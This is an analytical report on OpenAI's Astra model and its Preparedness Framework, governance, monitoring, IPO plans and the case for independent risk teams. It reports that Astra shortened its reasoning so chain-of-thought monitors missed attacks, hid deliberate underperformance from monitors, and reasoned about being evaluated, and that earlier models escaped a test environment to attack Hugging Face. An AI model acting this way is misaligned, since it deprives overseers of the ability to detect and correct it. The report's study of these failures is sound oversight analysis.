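### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's second safeguard is to monitor its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Since August, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all tool-based training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools.

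The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the model being monitored. If a test used 1,000 chips to run Astra, the monitors would need roughly another 200. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which is slightly too strong because the estimate doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing and varies widely between workloads. Monitoring is still a large recurring expense, and it produces nothing to sell.

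Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor because it writes down less of its reasoning and leaves out more of the incriminating parts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the release.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to follow an arbitrary rule while thinking, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of medium length, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with this much control over its reasoning could also keep a plan out of it.

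Astra also needs written reasoning less than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on mathematics problems without letting them write anything down. The hardest problems that Astra could solve about half the time would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the hardest that Sol could solve at the same rate. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

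In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some successful attacks, so the monitor missed attacks it had always caught before. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

That last result is the main reason not to give up on monitoring, since breaking into a system leaves obvious traces whatever the model writes, but deliberate underperformance does not leave such traces. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no evidence that Astra does this without instructions, but the framework depends on test scores. For example,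 in AI self-improvement, which OpenAI rated below High, Astra scored below the indicative threshold on a test of debugging research experiments.

OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not specify the limit. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute found the same trend in frontier models generally and concluded that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

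### Who assessed Astra, and what the Safety Advisory Group recommended

The system card has a long chapter called "Preparedness", but it does not appear to credit the Preparedness team with any of the work. OpenAI attributes the browser and operating-system tests to "internal experts" and most of the other results to "we". OpenAI has denied disbanding the team, and the lack of credit is weak evidence that it did, because system cards seldom credit particular teams.

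The card is more specific about outside testers. Irregular tested hacking, SecureBio tested biology, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested alignment. Apollo had only three days, and could see the model's reasoning for only two. Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it found was not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute couldn't finish testing whether people can monitor Astra during long tasks.

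These limits are hard to reconcile with a company that had slowed down to be careful. OpenAI held back its largest training run for at least ten days after announcing the hold, but the people checking whether Astra was deceptive had three days. OpenAI spent most of the delay rebuilding its own systems.

In the card's one relevant sentence on the SAG, OpenAI writes that its internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards "are sufficient for Astra's public launch". This most naturally means that the SAG recommended release and leadership agreed, but the sentence gives only leadership's conclusion and would still be accurate if the SAG had asked for conditions or more time. OpenAI did not publish the recommendation or mention any dissent.

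The card also does not make clear who decided that Astra was Critical. For GPT-6 Sol and another smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI wrote that the SAG had enough evidence to recommend a rating below Critical. The corresponding passage for Astra is in the first person plural. The SAG presumably made that judgement too, since that is its job under the framework.

### Each step against the framework

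The table sets OpenAI's actions beside the framework's rules for Critical models, including the order to halt development until a Critical standard exists.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Relevant rule | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new controls | Extreme caution if OpenAI forecasts a Critical model | Yes, if this counts as a forecast |
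| Two weeks, dates not published | Paused some reinforcement learning | Halt if the model is Critical and no standard exists | Unclear, because the pause was partial and OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face |
| 18 August | Kept its largest run on hold but continued smaller ones | The same | Only if Astra did not yet count as Critical, or a standard already existed |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run under new requirements | Adequate safeguards during development | Yes, by OpenAI's own assessment |
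| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | Halt unless a Critical standard exists | Yes, if the new requirements are that standard |
| 3 September | Released Astra with limited cyber access | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Yes, by OpenAI's own assessment |

The 25 days between the warning and the confirmation are the most awkward period. If OpenAI had declared Astra Critical on 7 August, it would have had to stop all development of the model until it had written a Critical standard. It had not published one, and on 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" the stronger security requirements. Because OpenAI's official position was only that it couldn't rule out Critical, it could continue work that met its new controls. By the time it confirmed the rating, the requirements were in place, so it no longer had to stop development.

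There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the confirmation for this reason. Testing a model against real browsers takes time, and the company announced its suspicion when it could have kept quiet. But companies have an incentive under the framework to confirm a Critical rating slowly. They must stop once the rating is confirmed, so a company that takes three weeks to confirm it can use that time to build safeguards it would otherwise have had to stop and wait for. Treating "cannot rule out" as Critical would remove this incentive.

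It is also unclear whether a written Critical standard exists. OpenAI has described many measures, such as isolation, encryption and monitoring, and in the system card it calls them its strongest safeguards yet. But it has not published anything it calls a Critical standard, so outsiders can't check whether the measures meet it.

### Astra as a test of the new arrangement

In the weeks after the July 2026 change, OpenAI took only days to recognise a dangerous model and act on the finding. It chose the stricter rating when the evidence was mixed, delayed a major product and, by its own account, accepted great cost and delays to its research. This counts against the most pessimistic interpretation of the change, that OpenAI could no longer recognise such a model or act on the finding.

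The episode may also support the argument for merging safety with research. To fix its training systems, OpenAI had to review its research workloads one at a time and decide which could safely resume. Researchers, security engineers and safety staff would all have had to agree, which was probably easier with a single vice-president over research and safety. This is a guess, since OpenAI's four main posts about Astra do not name anyone involved or mention Saachi Jain, the head of safety to whom the risk leaders report. Pachocki briefed reporters in August.

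Astra was an easy case in some respects, because its danger was in one well-defined area with plenty of tests, several of which OpenAI had already used for GPT-5.6. A research leader for cybersecurity could have handled it without talking to the leader for biology, so Astra's case doesn't show whether anyone would notice a danger that combines two areas.

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its models had just attacked another company, the White House was following the release, and reporters were asking about the Preparedness team. OpenAI would have taken a cyber warning seriously that August under almost any management structure. A better test of the structure would be a borderline result in a less prominent field when nobody outside the company was paying attention, though the public might never hear of it.

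Nobody can say how the old arrangement would have handled the same model, either. A head of Preparedness might have insisted on a full halt on 7 August or on giving Apollo three weeks, or he might have done exactly what OpenAI did. The same people may even have run the tests, if Engadget was right that only Scandinaro had moved.

### The framework OpenAI promised to rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one, covers training as well as release, and better reflects the environments in which models work. It also intended to involve outside organisations.

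The Hugging Face attack shows why. The framework mainly classifies models by capability, and most of its requirements apply once OpenAI releases a model. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the required safeguards apply to release and to wide internal use. A test with a few models and weakened refusals is not a release, and arguably not wide internal use. The framework therefore had no clear rule for a situation in which the models could do real damage.

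When the current version of the framework came out in 2025, the newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised its clearer structure and its attention to misalignment inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance is required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra decision supports that objection. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient when its own planted-system test had produced a zero and the UK institute had found a 12% rate of out-of-bounds attacks, and the framework has no rule for weighing one result against the other.

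OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases could help with this. Anyone writing a safety case for Astra would have to state a claim, such as that the model won't attack systems outside its task, and explain why the evidence supports it despite the UK institute's result. A reviewer could reject the explanation. But the guidelines are not mandatory, and the 2025 framework requires only a Safeguards Report, which OpenAI does not have to publish in full.

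In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice at three stages: research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction. In August it was giving staff up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm was false, so the human decision is now much the slowest part of an emergency stop. The automatic cut-off doesn't require that decision when a model reaches the internet, which was the failure that mattered most in July.

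These concrete improvements are more useful than another statement of principle. But the document only describes what OpenAI does, and a company can change its practices more quietly than a published commitment.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further, proposing that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Under any single company's framework, a careful developer that delays loses ground to rivals that carry on, and shared limits would address that weakness. OpenAI's existing clause on rivals deals with the problem by allowing the company to lower its safeguards.

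The difficulty is deciding what to measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It takes little compute to calculate and gives a single number, unlike the framework's separate thresholds for each kind of danger. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He still offered to collaborate.

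The last objection is serious in light of Astra. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI thought this kind of training risky enough to pause in August. A developer could stay under a perplexity limit and still build a model that was Critical in cybersecurity, so the proposal would also need tests like the framework's.

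OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. If it has not, it has released three Critical models under a version that contains no standard for them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had any Critical models.

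## The planned share sale and the push to focus on ChatGPT

While OpenAI was slowing Astra, it was also preparing to sell shares to the public. TNW and Engadget connected the July 2026 change to that sale and to an instruction that staff cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. The connection is plausible, because OpenAI loses a lot of money and needs investors. But the two outlets got some of the background wrong, and the dates fit less well than they first appear.

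### Where the share sale stands

In an initial public offering (IPO), a private company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and people can then trade them on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The S-1 describes the company's finances, management and the main risks to investors. A company can submit a draft confidentially for the regulator to review before the public sees it. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026) points out that a confidential submission does not commit the company to an IPO.

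OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement for a public share sale, to the SEC (*Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, 2026). It said it was announcing this only because it expected the news to leak. It also said that it had not decided on timing and that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company".

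The listing date soon began to slip. On 25 June, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027 because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Four days later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) added that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Altman ruled out 2026 in September, telling Fortune that, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

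OpenAI has not announced a price for the IPO, so the best guide is what private investors will pay. In March they valued the company at $852 billion, including $122 billion of new money. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that OpenAI sought a $1.4 trillion valuation in its next round but cut it to $1.25 trillion in October after some investors objected. It also cut the amount it wanted to raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) put the total raised by early December at about $11 billion. OpenAI hasn't been able to fill even the smaller round at $1.25 trillion, so that valuation is probably somewhat high.

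OpenAI does not appear to have published an S-1 by early December, so nobody outside the process can check whether it describes safety governance as a risk to investors. The final version probably will, because buyers would want to know that a board committee can halt a release and that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety. OpenAI might also have to explain in the S-1 who manages catastrophic risk. Because investors can sue over a misleading S-1, it could be more informative than a spokesperson's two-sentence statement.

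### Who told staff to drop "side quests"

Engadget and TNW both attributed the instruction to Altman, but the earliest documented use of the phrase is by Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business. She told a company-wide meeting in March 2026, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The Wall Street Journal reported the remark on 16 March, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) also attributes it to her. Altman may well have repeated it later, and as chief executive he presumably agreed with it.

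Simo gave the instruction more than four months before the July 2026 change and nearly three months before OpenAI announced its draft S-1. If the instruction influenced the Preparedness team, it did so as a standing policy, not as a response to that summer's events.

Simo's main concern was productivity rather than ChatGPT. She wanted OpenAI to "nail" it, particularly for businesses, where Anthropic was strong. By August, OpenAI was telling shareholders that revenue from business customers had overtaken revenue from ChatGPT, according to TNW. "Focus on ChatGPT" is therefore a loose description of a policy that favoured whatever OpenAI could sell, which increasingly meant tools for companies.

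The best-known product OpenAI cut was Sora, its video generator. On 24 March it announced that it would close the app, the website and the service that let other developers use the model. Sora had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. It also used a lot of computing power, which every leading developer was short of at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the closure ended a deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though no money had changed hands. Sora's researchers stayed and turned to simulating the physical world for robotics.

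A less famous case is more like the Preparedness team's. In April, OpenAI "decentralised" OpenAI for Science, a unit that Kevin Weil had been hired to lead. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported that the unit no longer existed but that its work would continue within other research groups. The Financial Times reported something very similar about Preparedness three months later. The April case shows that OpenAI was willing to pursue its new focus by breaking up a specialist group and dispersing its work, without necessarily ending it.

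TNW asked whether a safety function counts as a side quest. Testing probably doesn't, since OpenAI needs it for every major release. A manager told to cut distractions could more easily cut forecasting first, because spending six months on a danger that no current model poses doesn't bring any launch closer.

### Altman gives up direct oversight of safety

At the staff meeting where OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He moved safety into Chen's research organisation and security into Brockman's scaling organisation, the technology journalist Heath (2026) reported. Axios, citing The Information, reported that the change was meant to free Altman to raise capital and secure data centres and other computing resources.

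This makes the July merger of safety and research look less sudden. Chen was already responsible for safety when he put Glaese in charge of both, so the July memo completed a move that Altman had begun four months earlier, before the attack on Hugging Face, the draft S-1 and Heidecke's exit.

The March change is also the clearest case of OpenAI's need for money altering how it supervised safety. Altman handed over the safety teams partly to spend more time on fundraising. He kept the final decision on releases but had less day-to-day contact with the people producing the evidence.

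### The executives who left around August

Reports of the departures disagree about titles, mostly because several people had changed jobs in the spring.

| Person | Post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of applications, then of "AGI deployment" from March | Medical leave from April, gave up the full-time post in July and became a part-time adviser |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer until April, then head of special projects | Announced his departure around 11 August |
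| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer from December 2025 | OpenAI announced her departure on 13 August |
| Chloé Bakalar | Ethics lead from August 2025 | Had left by mid-August |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | Announced in July that he was leaving |

TNW used Simo's older title. Fortune (2026) gives the later one and reports that she oversaw more than half of OpenAI's workforce. The dates for Lightcap and Dresser come from *OpenAI首席营收官突然离职 本周第二位核心高管出走* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Sarah Friar remained OpenAI's chief financial officer throughout.

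TNW cited Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI by mid-August. Three of the five people in the table ran parts of the business. Simo, the most senior business executive, left for health reasons, and Lightcap, the former operating chief, left to start something new. OpenAI replaced Dresser, its head of revenue, after eight months. The pattern looks more like general instability than the retreat from safety that some commentators saw, since a company that was simply sacrificing safety to sales would not normally lose all three in about five weeks. Instability could harm safety work too, because new managers take time to learn what their staff do.

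The exits concentrated power. eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role* reports that Brockman, Friar and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, divided Simo's responsibilities, and that Dresser was to report to Brockman. Brockman had also overseen security since March, so from July he was responsible for both protecting the models and much of the work of selling them.

The choice of Dresser's successor suggests that these two jobs don't always conflict. OpenAI hired Dali Rajic, president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company owned by Alphabet. Brockman said Rajic's security experience had become more important as companies decided how to adopt AI models with stronger hacking abilities, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI首席营收官丹尼斯离职，系本周第二位出走核心高管* (2026). OpenAI sells security products under its Daybreak programme, so work on cyber risk can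 earn money in a way that work on whether a model could help somebody design a virus mostly can't. If commercial pressure affected preparedness work, it would probably affect biology, forecasting and combinations of risks before cybersecurity.

### Revenue, losses and the comparison with Anthropic

Technology companies often report annualised revenue, or a "run rate", which is revenue from a short period extended over a year. A company that earned $4 billion in one month would have a run rate of $48 billion, whatever it had earned in earlier months. OpenAI's run rate was about $40 billion in August 2026, up more than 66% since the end of 2025, according to CTech. It was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the November figure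 was roughly 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion.

Run rates are easy to inflate. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October figure of about $50 billion was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number. Quarterly results are a better basis for comparison, and both companies' figures are available for July through September.

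| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | -109% | 15% |

Most of these figures are from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), but OpenAI's operating loss is from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Many reports instead give $10.9 billion, an adjusted loss that leaves out some costs and so isn't comparable with Anthropic's unadjusted $567 million. On the adjusted measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, while Anthropic made a profit of 15 cents on the dollar. Anthropic's numbers come from its IPO filing and OpenAI's from leaks, so Anthropic's are more reliable.

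The two companies also count sales through partners differently. In a hypothetical sale, a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $30 cost. OpenAI, for some partners, would record only the $70 it receives. Anthropic's lead in revenue is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks. The difference does not affect losses, because the developer is left with $70 under either method.

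CTech's August comparison probably understated the gap. It used an estimated run rate of $47 billion for Anthropic, whose revenue for that quarter works out to nearly $68 billion a year.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. It has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Forlini, so it could continue at that rate for nearly three years. But it told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and it can't do that without selling far more products or shares.

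The disappointing numbers came too late to explain anything that happened in July 2026. Friar told a conference that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 20% that month and its business revenue rose 32%. If commercial pressure influenced the July change, it came from chasing Anthropic rather than from worry about stalling sales.

### Did the share sale cause the July 2026 change?

One reason to suspect a link is the timing, since OpenAI announced its draft S-1 in June and reportedly disbanded the team at the end of July. Engadget reported that OpenAI said it was "streamlining" before the IPO, but did not name a speaker. OpenAI had already dispersed one specialist unit in the spring as part of its new focus, and Altman had already handed safety to someone else so that he could raise money. Together these facts make it reasonable to ask whether disbanding Preparedness was part of the same effort.

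The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, though. By the end of June, OpenAI was already considering delaying the share sale to 2027, so no obvious deadline required it to reorganise in July. A company can prepare a year ahead, and Friar said in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", as quoted by Fortune (2026), but her example was how it measured revenue. OpenAI had also closed two safety teams in 2024, long before it filed for an IPO, so it doesn't need a share sale as a reason to reorganise safety work.

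Saving money is an even less convincing motive. Suppose the team had 50 members who each cost $2 million a year, both generous guesses. Closing it and dismissing everybody would have saved $25 million a quarter, about 0.2% of OpenAI's operating loss, but nobody appears to have lost a job. Investors would not have cared much about OpenAI having one fewer team, and a company planning to list would want to avoid headlines about disbanding its catastrophic-risk team just after its models had attacked another company.

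If OpenAI's denial is accurate, there is very little to explain, because a company preparing for an IPO has no particular reason to move Scandinaro to another job. Brockman said the wider restructuring was meant to bring closer integration, which OpenAI could have wanted even without a share sale.

But Brockman's explanation doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Anthropic was ahead in the market when OpenAI adopted the shorter release cycles that Chen cited in July. Bringing safety staff in earlier could make the models safer and get them to customers sooner, and the executives involved may have wanted both.

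The training pause and the delay to Astra are better evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI having put revenue ahead of safety altogether. They are less useful as evidence about July. After the attack on Hugging Face, another escape could have damaged the IPO far more than a few weeks' delay, so a cautious investor would have recommended much the same thing as a cautious safety researcher. The delay also turned out to be affordable, because OpenAI's run rate rose by about $10 billion between August and the end of September.

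Altman's remark about an "ill-advised moment" has the same limitation. He cited safety as a reason to postpone the IPO when he could have blamed the market, but safety was probably not the only consideration. Bloomberg had reported in June that the market was a reason, and investors resisted his price in October.

On this evidence, the share sale is unlikely to have been the main cause of the July 2026 change. Competition with Anthropic is a more plausible commercial influence, since it helps explain the shorter release cycles, the push for business customers and Altman's move away from supervising safety. That competition would have had much the same effect even if OpenAI had never submitted an S-1. However, nobody has published a memo or a named account that connects the competition to the decision about Scandinaro's post.

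## Reactions, and the case for and against a separate risk team

Very few people commented on the July 2026 change under their own names. OpenAI denied the report within days, and by the autumn the company's critics were more concerned with the attack on Hugging Face and the dismissal of three safety researchers.

### Reactions before 18 August

Nearly all the staff reaction came from the Financial Times's anonymous sources. One spoke of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about the company's focus, and CTech relayed accounts of growing frustration and burnout among employees. TNW attributed the frustration to repeated reshuffles. It isn't publicly known how many sources there were or whether any of them worked on preparedness. They were describing a summer of departures and reorganisations, so the reported disbanding explains at most part of their unhappiness.

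TNW also wrote that Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment, had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. This probably wasn't a new comment. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reported that Leike said almost the same thing when he resigned in May 2024, and the Financial Times may have quoted that earlier remark as background.

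Engadget mentioned an unnamed AI analyst who compared the turnover in OpenAI's safety jobs to a Harry Potter curse, presumably the one that keeps any Defence Against the Dark Arts teacher from lasting more than a year. Engadget applied the comparison to Johannes Heidecke and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar. It fits the heads of Preparedness better, since Mądry and Candela each held the job for about nine months or less and Scandinaro for about five.

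The political reactions that TNW listed were all about the attack on Hugging Face. House Democrats had demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, a British regulator was monitoring the problem, and Hugging Face's chief executive wanted AI companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents. Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members of Congress in making that demand for answers on 10 August, before the Financial Times story came out.

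### Reactions after the denial

Engadget and TNW added the denial to their articles but kept the earlier criticism, including the analyst's joke. Neither Leike nor the analyst appears to have commented further.

On 2 September, Representative Casar said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been transparent enough in its answers (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). The complaint was again about security incidents. No investor appears to have commented publicly on the reported disbanding, which is unsurprising because OpenAI is private and its investors were negotiating over its price.

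In July, after the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. The letter shows that hundreds of OpenAI employees were willing to criticise the industry's direction publicly, but it was about the speed of development, so it doesn't show what they thought of the Preparedness team.

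### Why a company might want a separate team

In an invented example, a research leader for biology has to get a model ready for release on 1 June. On 20 May, one test gives a worrying result, and repeating it properly would take three weeks. She knows from experience that 19 out of 20 results like this are mistakes. If she asks for the delay, she will probably be wrong and everyone waiting for the model will know it, whereas letting the result go will probably be right and nobody will hear about it.

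But a one-in-20 chance of releasing a model that helps somebody make a weapon is far too high, so she should ask every time. That is easier in a team whose manager isn't responsible for a launch and expects most of the team's warnings to be false alarms.

Supporters of embedded staff can reply that this kind of independence matters little if the team can't stop anything. OpenAI's leadership could overrule the Preparedness team even under the 2023 framework. TNW made a similar point, writing that a central function can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on".

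A separate team can also compare risks across fields, which matters most when a model is just below the threshold in two of them. Saachi Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do this instead, but a dedicated team would have more time to look for combinations of risks that nobody has raised.

The third advantage is that outsiders know whom to hold responsible. If a model helps somebody attack a laboratory's computers and steal a pathogen's design, the leaders for biology and cybersecurity can each say it was the other's problem. A head of catastrophic risk can't do that, and will know so beforehand. But that person may take the blame for harm they had no power to prevent, and product managers may come to think of catastrophic risk as another department's job.

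### Why a company might prefer embedded staff

Researchers make many decisions that affect a model's safety before anyone tests it, such as which tools it can use, whether its training environment has an internet connection and what records to keep. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the models escaped through weaknesses in a test environment. A safety engineer helping to build that environment might have objected to its design, while a separate team that received only the test scores would have had no reason to.

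People who work with unfinished models every day may also notice odd behaviour that a scheduled test would miss. A separate team has to ask for a copy of the model, computing power and somebody's time to explain the results. Superalignment's trouble getting chips shows how serious this problem can be. Embedding also saves time, which matters more as release cycles shorten. Researchers who have to run the risk tests themselves may take the results more seriously.

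The main problem is that early access doesn't give anyone the right to refuse. An engineer may learn of a danger early but keep quiet because the manager who sets their pay has promised a launch date. Even without that pressure, someone who helped build the test environment knows why it has an internet connection and may find the reasons convincing, whereas an outsider would ask why it needs one at all. And if everyone shares responsibility for safety, each person can assume a colleague has already checked.

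The advantages of embedding risk staff with researchers come mostly from where they work and what they can see, while those of separation come mostly from who pays them, who can remove them and whether they can refuse. A company can combine the two by having risk staff work beside the researchers but answer to someone else.

### What investigators recommended after the loss of Columbia

NASA adopted a similar arrangement after losing the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam hit the shuttle's left wing shortly after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

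In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report gave NASA's organisation as much weight among the causes of the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its schedule and budget, and could also waive its technical requirements. NASA's safety offices depended on the programme for much of their funding. During the flight, engineers in effect had to prove that the damage was dangerous, when managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

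The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

This supports the case for independence, but it is a weak argument for the old Preparedness team. At OpenAI, the equivalent of granting a waiver is deciding that a model's safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive makes that decision. The Preparedness team was closer to NASA's safety offices before the accident, which had heads and staff but no authority to block a decision.

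NASA first tried to create technical authority as a separate structure, and within a few years moved to a more embedded version. Chief engineers and safety officers work alongside a project, but their technical authority and funding come through a separate chain, and they can take disagreements with the project manager up that chain. OpenAI's research leaders also work close to the models, but they report to Jain and then to Mia Glaese, who runs research as well as safety.

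The comparison is limited because a shuttle flew a few times a year and its engineers could inspect the same vehicle repeatedly, while OpenAI trains and tests models all the time. An authority that had to approve every experiment at OpenAI would need a very large staff or would slow research a great deal. It could reasonably limit its review to the more dangerous experiments, such as hacking tests on models with weakened refusals.

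### What banks have to do

Bank supervisors are more specific about independence. In its 2015 *Corporate governance principles for banks*, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, called for a risk function under a chief risk officer with enough standing, resources and access to the board. It said that officer should not be responsible for any business line that earns revenue, and that risk staff can work closely with business units but should be sufficiently independent of them.

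A bank's board should approve the appointment and dismissal of its chief risk officer, and the bank should publicly disclose any removal and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to announce Scandinaro's move. Instead, the public learned of it from press reports, and Engadget did not name the source of its confirmation. Glaese's double role would also be a problem, although running research is not quite the same as running a business that earns revenue.

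Some evidence suggests that these rules help. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. This is a correlation, and it may exist because cautious banks were more likely to hire strong risk officers. It is still better evidence than anyone has about the structure of AI companies.

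In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades in a unit that had its own risk managers. The bank's internal review found that some of them had not felt independent enough of the unit to ask hard questions or pass on their concerns effectively. Lack of independence is the usual objection to embedding risk staff, but JPMorgan also had a central risk function at the time.

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and failed the following March. The vacancy is a weak parallel to OpenAI's lack of a head of Preparedness. The bank's problems with interest rates and with depositors who were quick to withdraw had built up before the vacancy, and a new officer was in place when it collapsed.

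Unlike AI companies, banks can use decades of data to estimate many of their risks in money, so a risk officer can show that a trader has exceeded a limit. OpenAI's equivalent of such a limit is the phrase "sufficiently minimize", and an independent team that has to argue over what a phrase means will win less often than one that can point to a number.

### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has applied the standard corporate version of these ideas to AI companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) describes a model with three groups. The research and product teams create risks and have to manage them. A second group, such as a risk management team, advises and challenges them. The third group, internal audit, checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

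On this model, embedded staff belong to the first group and a separate Preparedness team would belong to the second. A company needs both, so the choice between them is partly a false one. If the Financial Times is right, the July 2026 change moved work from the second group into the first. If only Scandinaro moved, OpenAI may have lost only the most senior person in the second group. The Safety Advisory Group remains, though some of its members may manage the teams whose work they review.

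The value of a separate risk team depends heavily on whether it has the staff, computing power and access to gather its own evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that research teams find 80 of every 100 dangerous flaws. A separate team that runs its own tests might find half of the remaining 20, for a total of 90, while one that only reads the researchers' reports might find two more, for a total of 82. If OpenAI instead put the same people inside the research teams, those teams might find 86. In this example, embedding is better than a separate team that only reads reports, but worse than one that runs its own tests.

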